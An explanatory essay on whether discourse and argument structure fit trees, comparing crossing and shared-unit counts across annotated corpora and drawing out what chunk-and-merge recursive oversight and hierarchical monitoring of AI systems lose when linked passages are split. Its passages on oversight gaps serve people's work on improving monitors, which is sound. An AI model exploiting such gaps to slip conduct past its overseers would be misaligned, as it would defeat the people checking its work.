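# When documents and arguments are not trees, and what that means for recursive oversight

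## Trees, discourse units and recursive oversight

Discourse structure is the pattern of connections between the clauses and sentences of a text. For example, one clause may give the cause of another, a sentence may add detail to an earlier one, or two statements may contrast. Linguists and computer scientists have often drawn these connections as a tree, with the whole text at the top, passages below it and single clauses at the bottom. Recursive oversight, a family of methods for judging work too large for one person or one AI model, uses the same structure. An overseer splits the work into parts, has each part judged or summarized, and merges the results until a single judgement remains. Real texts and arguments also contain connections between the middle of one branch and the middle of another, which a tree cannot represent.

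### Units and relations

People who annotate texts for research start by cutting each text into discourse units, the smallest parts they work with. A unit is usually a clause, according to Webber, Egg and Kordoni's 2012 survey, *Discourse structure and language technology*, though the exact boundaries are a matter of choice. In *Representing Discourse Coherence* (2005), Wolf and Gibson cut at every full stop and semicolon, and at commas that separate clauses. They also made phrases like "John said that" separate units, because who said what matters in news reports.

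A discourse relation is a labelled link between two units or groups of units. Wolf and Gibson's annotators looked for relations by mentally putting a conjunction between two units and checking whether it read well. "Because" indicated cause and effect, for example, and "by contrast" indicated contrast. Some relations, unlike contrast, have a direction. In an elaboration, one unit adds detail to another, and the link points from the first to the second.

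Wolf and Gibson illustrate the trouble with trees by a passage of four sentences, which they adapted from practice material for an American school test. In paraphrase:

1. Schools tried to teach the history of science.
2. They also tried to teach logical thinking.
3. The first aim met with some success.
4. The second met with none.

Units 1 and 2 contrast two things to teach, and units 3 and 4 contrast two outcomes. Unit 3 elaborates on unit 1 by describing how the history teaching went, and unit 4 likewise elaborates on unit 2. The four relations are 1–2, 3–4, 3–1 and 4–2.

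### Crossings, shared units and long links

A tree is a structure in which every part except the root has exactly one parent and no path leads back to its start. A family chart with one founder at the top and one recorded parent per child is a tree. Discourse trees must usually also be projective, meaning that each branch covers an unbroken stretch of text. Zeldes, Aoyama and colleagues (2024) include this condition in their formal definition in *eRST*. Egg and Redeker point out in *How Complex is Discourse Structure?* that a tree over *n* units has at most *n* − 1 relations. The schools passage has four units and four relations, so a tree must leave out at least one relation.

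Two relations cross if their arcs intersect when drawn above the text in reading order. With the numbers 1 to 4 in a row, an arc from 3 back to 1 and an arc from 4 back to 2 cross between 2 and 3. Whether relations cross depends on the order of the units. If the writer had reported the failure before the success, the row would read 1, 2, 4, 3, the arc for logical thinking would sit inside the arc for history of science, and no arcs would cross. The passage would still not be a tree, because the four relations form a closed loop from 1 to 2 to 4 to 3 and back to 1.

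A unit can have several parents even when no arcs cross, as in Wolf and Gibson's example from a news story about a BMW driver in Germany. Unit 1 is the driver's promise to be polite, unit 2 identifies the speaker as a BMW driver, unit 3 gives his first name, and unit 4 adds the condition that trucks and timid drivers keep out of the left lane. A unit's parents are the units whose arrows point to it, so unit 1 has two parents, unit 2 and unit 4. The passage forms a directed acyclic graph, which means that following the arrows never leads back to the starting point, but any number of arrows can point to the same unit, as in a family chart that records both parents of every child.

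Whether a text forms a tree is also separate from how far apart its related units are. Suppose an essay's last sentence answers the question in its first, and everything between elaborates on the question. The link from last to first is as long as the text permits, but a tree can still represent the essay because every other arc nests inside that link and no unit needs a second parent. Wolf and Gibson found that crossing relations in their texts spanned much the same distances as relations in general.

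This difference matters in practice when a text is divided into chunks, each of which goes to one reader or one model call. A split relation is one whose two ends fall in different chunks. The schools passage contains a crossing, but it would normally fit in one chunk, where the reader sees all four sentences at once. The essay's final answer, however, might go to a reader who has never seen the question. Counts of crossings therefore measure how badly trees describe texts, which is related to, but not the same as, what an overseer loses by splitting them.

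### Are the crossings in the text?

Egg and Redeker defended the tree in 2010, using the schools passage among other cases. A tree analysis joins the two aims, joins the two outcomes, and attaches the second pair to the first with a single relation. The links from 3 to 1 and from 4 to 2 then come from the wording. "The first of these aims" and "the second" are anaphoric expressions, which get their meaning by pointing back to something earlier, and Egg and Redeker hold that this is different from a discourse relation. Wolf and Gibson had already objected to repairs of this sort. They argued that if a tree needs extra pointers to carry part of the structure, somebody has to decide which connections belong in the tree and which in the pointers, and they saw no principled way to decide.

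The disagreement over whether to call such a link a relation or anaphora matters to a theory of discourse, but it matters less to an overseer, because the dependence exists either way. A reader who gets only the sentence "the second met with none" cannot tell what failed. Egg and Redeker's argument does affect the numbers, though, because a corpus that counts every backward reference as a relation will show more crossings than one that does not.

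### Four traditions of annotation

The number of such links in an annotated corpus depends first on whether its annotators could record them. Most of the evidence in English comes from four traditions, which differ sharply on this.

Rhetorical Structure Theory, which William Mann and Sandra Thompson set out in 1988, represents each text as one tree that covers every unit. Most of its relations join a nucleus to a less important satellite. Part of the distinction, as Marcu explains in *The Rhetorical Parsing of Unrestricted Texts* (2000), is that a reader can understand the nucleus without the satellite, but not the satellite without the nucleus.

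The Penn Discourse Treebank records individual discourse relations without combining them into an overall structure. Its annotators saw one connective at a time, such as "but" or "then", and marked the smallest stretches of text needed for the relation. Crossing relations and shared units appear only when a researcher combines the separate annotations, and Egg and Redeker doubt that structures assembled this way are evidence against trees.

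Nicholas Asher and Alex Lascarides's Segmented Discourse Representation Theory represents whole texts as graphs. Two units can be linked by more than one relation. For example, in "John bought an apartment but then rented it out", the second event both follows the first and contrasts with it. The theory distinguishes subordinating from coordinating relations, but it has no equivalent of the nucleus.

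The Discourse Graphbank is Wolf and Gibson's collection of 135 news texts. Annotators could link any two units or groups of units, with no limit on crossing links or on how many parents a unit could have. Webber and colleagues call its graphs the most complex of the proposed structures and note that annotators did not have to document the basis for a link.

In Enhanced Rhetorical Structure Theory, the framework of Zeldes and colleagues, annotators first build the ordinary tree and then add secondary relations, which are links that do not fit in the tree. They may add one only where the text signals it clearly, for instance with a "but" that no relation in the tree accounts for.

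### Why trees suit summaries

Trees remain popular partly because they make summarizing simple. If every satellite is less important than its nucleus, one can delete satellites, along with everything below them in the tree, and be left with an extract of the text. Marcu (1997) built a theory of automatic summarization on this idea, with the stated assumption that trees are a good approximation of text structure.

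Webber and colleagues work through one of Marcu's examples, a ten-unit passage on the climate of Mars. Each nucleus passes its label up to the node above, and a unit ranks by the highest level that its label reaches. Taking units from the top of this ranking gives a summary of almost any length from the same tree. A two-unit summary contains the top-ranked unit, on Mars's frigid weather, and the second, on how most Martian weather consists of blowing dust or carbon dioxide. The next level down adds typical surface temperatures and the fact that frozen water never melts even at the summer pole, making a four-unit summary.

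The nuclearity principle extends this to large spans: a relation between two long stretches of text also holds between their most important units, or nuclei. In Marcu's example, John likes sweets, above all ice cream and chocolate; Mary, in contrast, likes fruit, especially bananas and strawberries. The contrast still holds between "John likes sweets" and "Mary likes fruit" without the lists of favourites. A summarizer that keeps only the nuclei therefore also preserves the relation.

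The principle has exceptions. Egg and Redeker mention relations of consequence, where both parts may be indispensable, and Webber and colleagues warn that omitting a condition can severely change a text's meaning. In the BMW driver example, removing the satellite about the left lane turns his grudging bargain into a plain promise to be polite.

The schools passage raises another problem for the principle. The two aims are equally important, and so are the two outcomes, so each pair has two nuclei. A single relation links the pairs, and the principle extends it to every combination of aim and outcome, including partial success with logical thinking, which is false. The tree shows that the outcomes belong to the aims, but not which outcome belongs to which aim. A summary reading "schools tried to teach history of science and logical thinking, with some success" would fit the tree but mislead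 its reader.

### Split, judge, merge

Recursive oversight organises judging as a tree. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes the general plan as breaking a task that people cannot reliably judge into easier subtasks, having people check those, and using their judgements to assess the main task. If a subtask is still too hard, the overseer splits it again.

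A clear case is the book summarizer that Wu, Ouyang and colleagues built at OpenAI and described in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). A fixed procedure cut a book into chunks, and a language model summarized each one. The model then summarized groups of those summaries, typically ten to thirteen at the first merge, and repeated the process until one summary remained. People could rate the model's work at any node without having read the book, which was the purpose of the design. The team estimated that collecting data from people who had read each book in full would have cost more than fifty times as much per example.

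This procedure builds its tree from the length of the book without considering which chapters elaborate on which, so it can separate passages whose relation fits a discourse tree perfectly. Wu and colleagues knew that later passages might lack context, so they gave the model as many earlier summaries from the same level as would fit. That helped, but it carries information only forward through the book, and only what the earlier summaries kept. They left open the question of how far natural tasks can be decomposed.

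Several other schemes share the pattern:

- In iterated amplification, a person breaks a question into subquestions, copies of an AI model answer them, and the person combines the answers. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, hoped that the pieces would come to depend on isolated facts from a large context.
- In debate, two AI systems argue over an answer, and a judge may need to settle only one contested step.
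- In recursive reward modelling, AI assistants trained on easier evaluations help people with harder ones.
- In layered monitoring, which Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, described in 2025, a model summarizes single interactions with Anthropic's Claude, then summarizes the summaries, and people review the cases it flags.
- For automated research, the 2026 forum post *Oversight of automated research via summarisation* explores having an AI system condense a large body of results for a human overseer.

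Merging summaries can also reveal connections. Sumers and colleagues give the example of a request to click a button on a website, which could be ordinary software testing or part of a scheme to defraud advertisers. No single interaction shows which it is, but a summary of hundreds may, if the lower summaries kept the details that form the pattern.

AI agents now work in the same way. In *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026), a parent agent divides a job among subagents, which can create subagents of their own, by default to a depth of three. Subagents with the same parent share no memory and cannot communicate with each other, so only the parent can notice a connection between their pieces. In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026), the agent must also judge whether the subtasks it invents have succeeded, because they come with no answer key.

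Arguments raise the same difficulty as texts. In an argument graph, the nodes are claims and premises, and the links show which ones support or attack others. One premise may support several conclusions in different branches. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers that each indicate an AI system is safe but all rely on the same unstated assumption. Ten reviewers could each be correct to approve one paper, and a verdict that combined their approvals would still be overconfident.

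Whether links like these threaten recursive oversight in practice depends on how often real texts and arguments contain them, which ones a hierarchical scheme loses, and when losing them changes an overseer's judgement.

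## How often relations cross or share units in newspaper text

Two counts from American news text dominate the debate over trees, and they differ widely. In the Discourse Graphbank, Wolf and Gibson found that they had to remove about one relation in eight to free the average article of crossings. In the Penn Discourse Treebank, Lee, Prasad and colleagues, in *Complexity of Dependencies in Discourse*, found 24 pure crossings among about 20,000 relations, or about one in 800. Most of the difference comes from what each group of annotators could record as a relation.

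### The Discourse Graphbank

The Graphbank's 135 articles average 545 words and 61 units, and the longest has 1,409 words and 143 units. Of these articles, 105 came from the AP newswire and 30 from the Wall Street Journal. The annotators were MIT undergraduates with eight to ten hours of training. Two of them cut every text into units together and then worked separately. Each first grouped neighbouring units that shared a speaker or a topic, then looked for relations among the units and groups.

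The two annotators made the same decision in 87.6% of cases, compared with the 24.7% expected by chance. Their kappa, which measures how much of the possible improvement over chance they achieved, was 0.84, where 1 means perfect agreement. In most of the mismatches in Wolf and Gibson's table of agreement (727 of 1,192), one annotator marked an elaboration where the other marked no relation.

A wire report about an aircraft fire illustrates how easily a crossing arises. In paraphrase:

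1. A flight took off from Heathrow.
2. Its engine caught fire ten minutes later.
3. The Department of Transport said so.
4. The pilot told the control tower that the fire was under control.

Unit 3 gives the source for units 1 and 2 together, while unit 4 elaborates on unit 2 alone. The arc from 4 back to 2 therefore crosses the arc from 3 back to the pair. The passage is ordinary and, unlike the schools passage, is not a list.

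Wolf and Gibson measured crossings by counting the fewest arcs they would have to delete from a text so that no arcs crossed. Suppose a text has the relations 1–3, 2–4, 3–5, 5–7 and 6–8. The arc 2–4 crosses both 1–3 and 3–5, and 5–7 crosses 6–8. Deleting 2–4 removes two crossings, and deleting either 5–7 or 6–8 removes the last one, so the text scores two. The measure is conservative because all five relations cross another, but the score counts only two.

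On average, 12.5% of a text's relations had to be removed to eliminate crossings. The median was 10.9% and the maximum 44.4%. Only seven of the 135 texts had no crossings, and those seven averaged 37 relations, compared with 126 in the others. Wolf and Gibson found that crossing relations span about the same distances as other relations. To account for text length, they divided each relation's length by the greatest length it could have had from its position in the text.

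Elaboration and similarity account for most of the crossings. Together they make up 84% of the relations deleted to eliminate crossings, compared with 61% of all relations long enough to cross anything. When Wolf and Gibson removed every elaboration from the collection, the average share of relations that had to be deleted fell from 12.5% to 4.96%. When they also removed similarity relations, it fell to 0.84%, and at least half the texts had no crossings left.

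It is hard to say how much of this drop comes from the nature of the two relations. Removing both leaves only 39% of the relations that could cross, and a graph with fewer arcs has fewer chances for crossings. Wolf and Gibson found that the more relations of any type they removed, the fewer crossings remained. The breakdown by type is also partly arbitrary, because when two relations cross only each other, either one can count as the one to delete. Still, it seems clear that crossings concentrate in elaboration, which is also where the annotators disagreed most.

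Some crossings in the Graphbank do not involve loose elaborations. In one Wall Street Journal sentence, a US official maintains that the Sandinistas had also broken a cease-fire, but acknowledges that it is never very clear who starts what. The Graphbank annotators linked the two statements as a violated expectation, the kind of relation that "although" expresses. A separate team had already annotated the same article as a tree under Rhetorical Structure Theory. Their tree does not relate the two statements, and could not, because that link would cross the one joining the sentence's interrupted subject to its verb.

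### How many units have several parents?

Wolf and Gibson also report that 41.22% of units have multiple parents, with as many as twelve for a single unit. Excluding elaboration relations lowers the share to 20.29%, and excluding similarity relations as well lowers it to 11.24%. The figure for multiple parents needs more caution than the one for crossings.

In the Graphbank, arrows run from the less important unit to the more important one, so a statement with two separate elaborations has two incoming arrows and counts as having two parents. A tree can represent that passage by making the statement the nucleus and each elaboration a satellite, but it cannot represent a satellite with two nuclei. The BMW driver's promise does violate the tree structure, because the unit that identifies the speaker attaches separately to both halves of what he said.

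The other reason is that the percentage seems to leave out units with no parent. In Wolf and Gibson's table, the smallest number of parents in the collection is one, but the unit with the BMW driver's first name has none. Units with more than one parent therefore probably make up less than 41% of all units.

### The Penn Discourse Treebank

Lee and colleagues studied how pairs of relations fit together in a million words of the Wall Street Journal. Each relation joins two stretches of text, which the Penn annotators call its arguments. In most pairs, either the relations shared no text or one whole relation was an argument of the other, and a tree allows both. The team then searched for four arrangements that do not fit a tree.

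| Arrangement | Cases | Share of about 20,000 relations |
|---|---|---|
| Two relations share exactly the same argument | about 1,400 | 7.5% |
| An argument of one relation lies inside a larger argument of another | about 400 | 2% |
| Pure crossing | 24 | 0.12% |
| Two arguments overlap only in part | 4 | negligible |

(The numbers are approximate, and 1,400 out of 20,000 is 7% rather than 7.5%.)

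An article on life insurance contains an example of a shared argument. Salesmen used to target men as heads of household, but the speaker's family has two incomes, so the speaker would want to leave the surviving husband enough money to pay off the mortgage. "But" and "so" take exactly the same clause, the one about the two incomes, as an argument. "But" contrasts it with past practice, and "so" introduces a conclusion drawn from it.

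Lee and colleagues illustrate an argument inside a larger one with a report on Japanese retailers who hesitate to enter the American market. The executives say retailing is sensitive to local culture, and an unstated "for example" connects this to the European and Canadian companies that stumbled in the United States. The "and" that follows takes a slightly longer stretch as its first argument, that the Japanese *have watched* those companies stumble. Its second argument is that they fret about their own chances.

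Joshi (2010), in *Dependencies at the Sentence Level and at the Discourse Level*, gives a clear case of pure crossing. A spokesman for a marketing association says he sympathizes with workers who feel under pressure. The article mentions that his association is lobbying against a bill on telephone monitoring, then returns to the spokesman, who says "but" the only way to find out how people are doing is to listen. After one more sentence, the article reports that a company called Spiegel "also" opposes the bill. "But" joins the two halves of the quotation. "Also" connects Spiegel's opposition to the lobbying, which is mentioned between those halves, so the two relations cross.

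The partial overlap comes from coverage of a financial scandal. One man said the evidence pointed to wrongdoing by a Mr Keating and others, although he alleged no specific violation. A California official said he also saw evidence of crimes. The annotators included "he said" in the first argument of "although". They left those words out of the first argument of "also" but included the whole "although" clause. The two arguments share the statement about wrongdoing, but each contains words that the other lacks.

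Lee and colleagues argued that crossings and partial overlaps do not belong to discourse structure. They explained crossings through discourse adverbials, which are connectives such as "also", "later" and "for instance". A conjunction such as "because" takes both of its arguments from its grammatical surroundings, but an adverbial takes only one that way. Its other argument is anaphoric, so on this view the link to it is not part of the tree. Joshi later stated that every pure crossing in the corpus involves at least one discourse adverbial.

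Attribution explains the partial overlaps. It relates a person to a statement, whereas a discourse relation holds between two statements or events. Without "he said", one argument in the Keating example fits inside the other. Lee and colleagues added that, with only four such cases, annotator errors may also be responsible.

Neither explanation accounts for shared arguments. "But" and "so" in the insurance example are both conjunctions, and no attribution is involved, so Lee and colleagues concluded that a theory of discourse must allow a unit to have several parents. The explanations also fail for some cases where one argument contains another. In a report on a falling pound, the argument of "however" is the Federal Reserve's decision to buy pounds, while the argument of "meanwhile" is that decision together with the fall that prompted it. The extra text in the larger argument consists of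 several clauses about exchange rates, with no attribution such as "he said" to remove.

Two years later, the team concentrated on shared arguments in *Departures from Tree Structures in Discourse* (Lee, Prasad and colleagues, 2008). Egg and Redeker report its main count as 349 cases, or 4.2% of all places where a subordinate clause comes before a sentence with its own connective. In one case, the London share index closed 2.4% down on the week, although it had recouped some of its earlier losses. London was weak throughout Friday's trading, however. The clause about recouped losses is an argument of both "although" and "however".

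Egg and Redeker looked up the original article and found a paragraph break just before the sentence about Friday. They read "however" as a contrast between two whole paragraphs, which a tree can represent. The Penn rule of marking the smallest sufficient stretch of text steered annotators away from this reading. In every case Egg and Redeker examined where a connective's first argument lay further back, that argument was the nucleus of a longer passage that ran up to the connective.

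### Egg and Redeker's case against the Graphbank

Egg and Redeker's main target was the Graphbank, which has 9,619 relations over 8,235 units. They describe this as 14.4% more relations than one would expect from trees. The surplus of 1,384 is 14.4% of the relations, but it should be measured against the number of units, which makes it 16.8%. Strictly, the surplus is larger, because each of the 135 texts has its own tree and a tree has one fewer relation than it has units. The trees together can therefore hold only 8,235 − 135 = 8,100 relations, and 9,619 exceeds that by 18.8%.

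However, the figure of 9,619 may be too high. It equals the total of Wolf and Gibson's table of agreement between annotators, which includes entries where one annotator marked a relation and the other marked none. One annotator has 715 such blanks and the other 396. If the figure came from that table, the annotators marked 8,904 and 9,223 relations. These counts still exceed the limit for trees, by 9.9% and 13.9%, but by less than the published figure suggests.

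Egg and Redeker then went through the first 14 texts, which have 138 surplus relations, to see where the surplus came from.

Two passages can mention the same thing without one developing the other. Linguists call the repetition of words and topics cohesion and distinguish it from coherence, which depends on how the passages relate in meaning. Egg and Redeker argue that the Graphbank annotators often recorded cohesion as elaboration. Their main example is the first half of an article on money-market funds, which has 23 units, 27 relations and 19 crossings. It is worse than average by Wolf and Gibson's measure, since at least six of the relations (22%) must be removed to eliminate the crossings.

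One of those relations marks a sentence about the average maturity of the funds' investments as an elaboration of a sentence about how compound yields assume reinvested dividends. Both sentences concern funds, but neither explains the other. Removing this relation reduces the crossings from 19 to 11. Removing five more long-distance elaborations eliminates another ten, and attaching one relation to a whole quotation instead of its second half eliminates the last.

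The same pattern appears across the 14 texts. Elaborations that add detail make up 36% of all relations but 69% of those that skip six or more units. Many of them attach a unit that already has another connection. Egg and Redeker calculate that they could delete 87 to 90 of these, depending on the annotator, without disconnecting any unit from its text. That would remove about 63–65% of the surplus.

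**Repeated attribution.** News reports often interrupt a quotation to name the speaker. In one Graphbank text, an acting fire chief praises a colleague as an aggressive firefighter who loved his work, the reporter names the chief, and the quotation continues. The annotators linked the chief's name to both halves of the quotation and the halves to each other. Egg and Redeker attach the name only to the first half and treat the second as an elaboration of it, since a reader can infer that the speaker has not changed. Egg and Redeker found 11 such double attributions, or 8% of the surplus.

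**Lists.** One article describes how students learn to run an automated workshop and then lists the steps: retrieving raw materials, moving parts with a robot arm, and shaping them on a lathe. The Graphbank annotators linked each step to the opening statement and to every other step. For *n* steps, this gives *n* links to the statement and *n*(*n* − 1)/2 among the steps, or *n*(*n* + 1)/2 in total, which is six relations for three steps and 55 for ten. Egg and Redeker join the steps into one list and attach the list to the statement, which takes two relations however long the list is. Five lists account for 15 surplus relations, or 10.9%.

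This is a strong case against accepting the Graphbank's totals as they stand, but it does not account for the whole surplus. These headings cover at most 116 of the 138 relations, and fewer if any relation falls under two of them, so at least one or two per text remain. The largest group, the detail elaborations, is also only presumed to be removable. Egg and Redeker wrote that deleting them "would seem safe" because they probably reflect word overlap, and they named careful manual checking of such links as their next step.

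### Does the distinction between structure and anaphora go in a circle?

Both defences of the tree distinguish links that belong to the structure from anaphoric links, which only refer back to earlier text. Wolf and Gibson had already objected to an earlier version of this distinction, which Bonnie Webber and co-authors proposed in 1999. According to Wolf and Gibson, that proposal allowed anaphoric relations to cross other relations, but also used the ability to cross as one criterion for calling a relation anaphoric. Under that definition, no text could contain a structural relation that crosses another, because any relation that crossed another would count as anaphoric.

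Lee and colleagues sorted connectives by grammatical class, so a dictionary is enough to label "also" an adverbial before knowing whether it crosses anything. Their finding that all the crossings involve adverbials is therefore not true by definition, as it would be if they had defined the class by whether its members cross. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all connectives were adverbials and that crossings occurred at random. The chance that each of the 24 crossing pairs would contain at least one adverbial would then be about one in a thousand.

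Evidence from Czech suggests that adverbials are not the only connectives that can reach back over intervening text. Poláková and Mírovský, in *Anaphoric Connectives and Long-Distance Discourse Relations in Czech*, searched a large collection of Czech journalism for relations whose two arguments are not adjacent. They found 636, or 11.7% of the relations between sentences and 3.5% of all relations. Ten of the 20 most common connectives among these 636 were coordinating conjunctions.

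This is partly a matter of labels, since Czech grammars class *však* ("however") as a conjunction and English grammars class its equivalent as an adverb. But the ordinary Czech words for "and" and "but" also had distant arguments in 9% and 10% of their uses between sentences. These cases are weaker evidence against trees than they look, because a distant argument need not produce a crossing, and 96 of the 636 relations connect the opening sentences of two paragraphs. Poláková and Mírovský note that some of these may be links between whole adjacent paragraphs. Egg and Redeker made the same point about the London share index.

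*Discourse Structure in Simultaneous Spoken Turkish* (Demirşahin, 2012) discusses an example that fits the scheme even less well. An employee complains about a manager who comes in every morning, asks why the work is not ready and gets on people's nerves. The employee then says "Well, because" and explains that a task handed out at a quarter to six obviously won't be ready. The Turkish word for "because" is a conjunction, but here it introduces an answer to the manager's question from the middle of the story. Demirşahin saw no anaphor that could account for the link and considered other explanations: the attribution in "asks why", an omitted clause that the listener fills in, or the repeated verb.

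Any of these may be correct, but if each new counterexample leads to a new exemption, the claim that structure forms a tree again becomes impossible to refute. Demirşahin (2015), in *The discourse structure of Turkish*, examined annotated written and spoken texts and concluded that some departures from trees can be explained without changing the meaning of the text, but others have to be part of the theory.

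Grammatical class helps little with the Graphbank, because half of the deleted relations are elaborations. The linguist Alistair Knott observed that elaboration has no characteristic connective, as cause has "because", so there is often no word to classify. Knott inferred that elaborations obey looser rules than other relations, which is consistent with the drop in crossings to 4.96% when Wolf and Gibson removed them. Looser rules for elaborations do not explain why similarity relations contribute so much to the remaining crossings. The distinction has an independent test that works fairly well in English for relations with a connective, but for most of the Graphbank's crossings it still depends on an analyst's judgement about each link.

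### Why 12.5% and 0.12% do not contradict each other

The two percentages differ by a factor of about 100, but they describe different things.

| | Discourse Graphbank | Penn Discourse Treebank |
|---|---|---|
| Relations | Any link between units or groups, including attribution | Links that a connective expresses, or that a reader infers between neighbours |
| What they join | Clauses and groups of clauses, chosen beforehand | Whatever stretch of text the relation needs |
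| The annotators' task | Connect every unit to the rest of the text | Take one connective and find its smallest sufficient arguments |
| The percentage | Relations to delete, averaged over texts | Crossing cases divided by all relations |

The choice of relations probably matters most. Demirşahin considers a direct comparison impossible because the Graphbank counts attribution and the link that rejoins an interrupted clause as discourse relations, while the Penn corpus counts neither. Elaboration makes an even bigger difference. When two passages shared only a mention of the same person or thing, the Penn annotators recorded this only for neighbouring sentences, under a separate label that does not count as a discourse relation. Graphbank annotators could link such passages across any distance, and Egg and Redeker say these links are why the Graphbank has so many crossings.

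The Penn search may also have missed some crossings. Joshi's slides describe it as comparing consecutive connectives, so it might not have counted crossings between relations whose connectives were further apart.

Removing the relations that the Penn annotators did not record brings the two figures closer together, as expected if the choice of relations explains most of the gap. Without elaboration and similarity, the Graphbank figure is 0.84%, about seven times the Penn figure instead of 100 times. The comparison is rough, because a graph with fewer relations would have fewer crossings in any case.

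Arguments are shared more often in a Turkish count that includes implicit relations. *A description of Turkish Discourse Bank 1.2* (Zeyrek and Er, 2022) covers 40,000 words of fiction, biography, editorials and magazine articles, annotated in the Penn style. It reports 872 shared arguments among 3,210 explicit and implicit relations, or about 27 for every 100 relations, compared with seven in the Penn count. In 632 of these cases neither relation had a connective in the text, and in only 41 did both. The Penn count probably included few implicit relations, which produce most of the sharing in Turkish, because its total of 20,000 relations is close to the number of explicit connectives that Joshi gives for that corpus.

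This kind of sharing is common because three sentences are enough to produce it. If the first leads to the second and the second leads to the third, the middle sentence belongs to two relations. Whether that breaks a tree depends on how the relations are drawn. Egg and Redeker can use the nuclearity principle to join the first two sentences and attach the third to the pair. Penn-style annotation has no such device, so the middle sentence has two parents. Even so, Demirşahin finds it striking that neither camp entirely eliminated units with several parents.

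There is less evidence on pure crossings in Turkish. Aktaş, Bozsahin and Zeyrek, in *Discourse Relation Configurations in Turkish and an Annotation Environment*, list crossing among the arrangements that their software has to handle, but they give no counts. They made up their example of crossing, though they took their examples of the other arrangements from real texts.

### What a reader of one chunk loses

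A reader who sees only one chunk still needs several of the links that defenders of the tree explain away. In the schools passage, for example, if a new chunk starts at the sentence in which Spiegel "also" opposes the bill, the reader can tell that somebody else opposes it, but not who. This is true whichever side is right about what kind of link is missing.

The fire chief's tribute is another example. A tree needs only one attribution, because a reader who has seen the first half of the quotation knows who is still speaking. A reader given only the second half sees praise from an unnamed person, and a summary that drops the quotation marks would turn it into the newspaper's own opinion. Likewise, someone who reads only the last item in the workshop list learns that parts are shaped on a lathe, but not that students learn to do this. Egg and Redeker can safely leave out the extra relations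 because their tree covers the whole text.

By contrast, a reader of one chunk would not need the link between the funds' average maturity and the definition of compound yields. The Graphbank therefore includes relations that are unnecessary for such a reader, and the Penn count omits many that the reader may need, such as the link between a pronoun and a name in an earlier paragraph.

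## How many relations a tree leaves out across genres

The Graphbank and Penn counts come from news text, and neither project started from a tree. Zeldes and colleagues started with complete trees for 213 English texts in 12 genres, then searched for relations that the text signals but the tree omits. They found 1,008 of these among 29,950 relations, or 3.37%. The share is much higher for some relations that matter when checking an argument. The method also misses omitted relations that have no clear signal.

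### Adding relations to a finished tree

In enhanced Rhetorical Structure Theory, two kinds of evidence can justify adding a secondary relation to the finished tree. One is an orphan, a connective that matches no relation in the tree. The other is a grammatical construction whose usual relation is missing from the tree, either a sentence that reports what somebody said or thought, or a clause that describes a noun.

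The sentence "We should strive for equality but also practicality" has two units, divided before "but". The tree joins them with a contrast, which accounts for "but". It can't hold a second relation between the same units, so "also" is an orphan, meaning that no relation in the tree accounts for it. The annotators added a secondary relation for "also", which marks equality and practicality as items in a list.

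A secondary relation can also cover different text from the relation in the tree. In a passage about a rainy day, the annotator treated several units as a comment that the day wasn't too bad. The passage also contains a "but", which signals a concession that runs in the opposite direction from the comment and involves a different part of the passage.

An example of the grammatical kind of evidence is a sentence claiming that arrogant people subconsciously know they have no friends and compensate for this. The annotator decided that the knowing causes the compensating, so they made the knowing the nucleus and the lack of friends a satellite that elaborates on it. But the sentence also has the usual form for attributing a thought to somebody, so a secondary attribution relation links the same two units.

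Annotators finish the tree before adding secondary relations. Otherwise, they might put the unmarked relation in the tree just because they could still record the one marked by the connective as a secondary relation. Secondary relations don't change which units are nuclei and which are satellites, so a summarizer that simply deletes satellites would produce the same extract with or without them.

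### Counts by genre

The texts come from the Georgetown University Multilayer corpus (GUM), which students build as part of a course in computational linguistics. A program detected the connectives and matched each one to the nearest suitable relation in the tree. Five annotators then corrected the program's output, which was necessary because fewer than a quarter of the connectives it had flagged as orphans were orphans.

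| Genre | Relations | Secondary relations | Share of relations | Orphans as a share of connectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video blogs | 2,942 | 193 | 6.56% | 21.1% |
| Conversations | 3,341 | 131 | 3.92% | 20.8% |
| Web forums | 2,606 | 100 | 3.84% | 12.5% |
| Political speeches | 2,179 | 76 | 3.49% | 13.6% |
| Fiction | 2,899 | 97 | 3.35% | 12.2% |
| Travel guides | 2,062 | 64 | 3.10% | 11.2% |
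| Interviews | 2,698 | 83 | 3.08% | 12.4% |
| Academic writing | 2,069 | 61 | 2.95% | 12.0% |
| Textbooks | 2,201 | 54 | 2.45% | 9.7% |
| Biographies | 2,303 | 53 | 2.30% | 8.8% |
| News | 1,933 | 43 | 2.22% | 10.2% |
| How-to guides | 2,717 | 53 | 1.95% | 5.6% |
| All | 29,950 | 1,008 | 3.37% | 12.9% |

Video blogs stand out because their speakers often begin a sentence with "And" or "So" to link it to something earlier. Without video blogs, the overall share of relations the tree leaves out falls to 3.02%. How-to guides have nearly as many connectives for their length as video blogs, but the tree accounts for almost all of them.

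Zeldes and colleagues also annotated 38 Wall Street Journal articles, the part of the RST Discourse Treebank set aside for testing parsers. They found 87 secondary relations among 2,580, or 3.37%, the same share as in GUM. The exact match is partly a coincidence, because they looked only for orphan connectives in these articles but also used grammatical evidence in GUM. Counting only GUM's 895 orphans would give at most 2.99%.

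The Journal's rate is also well above the 2.22% for GUM's own news stories. Zeldes and colleagues suggest this may be because GUM's stories are shorter than some of the Journal's long, complex articles. But GUM's news stories are longer on average, at about 700 words and punctuation marks, compared with about 550 for the Journal articles. A few very long articles could still raise the Journal's rate.

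Since this count, GUM has grown to 301 texts in 24 genres (Zeldes, 2026, *GUM Corpus V12*). The genres added to the original 12 include courtroom transcripts, argumentative essays, legal documents and mathematical proofs, which are closer to the material an overseer might have to check. The release announcement has no new percentage for secondary relations, but they would be easy to count because Georgetown University's *GUM* repository stores them in a separate column.

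### Which relations the tree omits

The omissions are uneven. The table below gives a selection of relations, with simplified definitions from Georgetown University's *What's new in GUM?* (2025).

| Relation | What it means | Secondary | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | The satellite is a result of the nucleus | 72 | 509 | 14.1% |
| Justification | The satellite makes the reader more willing to accept the writer's right to say the nucleus | 60 | 515 | 11.7% |
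| Concession | The writer wants the reader to look past a conflict between the two | 87 | 846 | 10.3% |
| Cause | The satellite is the cause of the nucleus | 39 | 627 | 6.2% |
| Condition | Whether the nucleus happens depends on the satellite | 19 | 465 | 4.1% |
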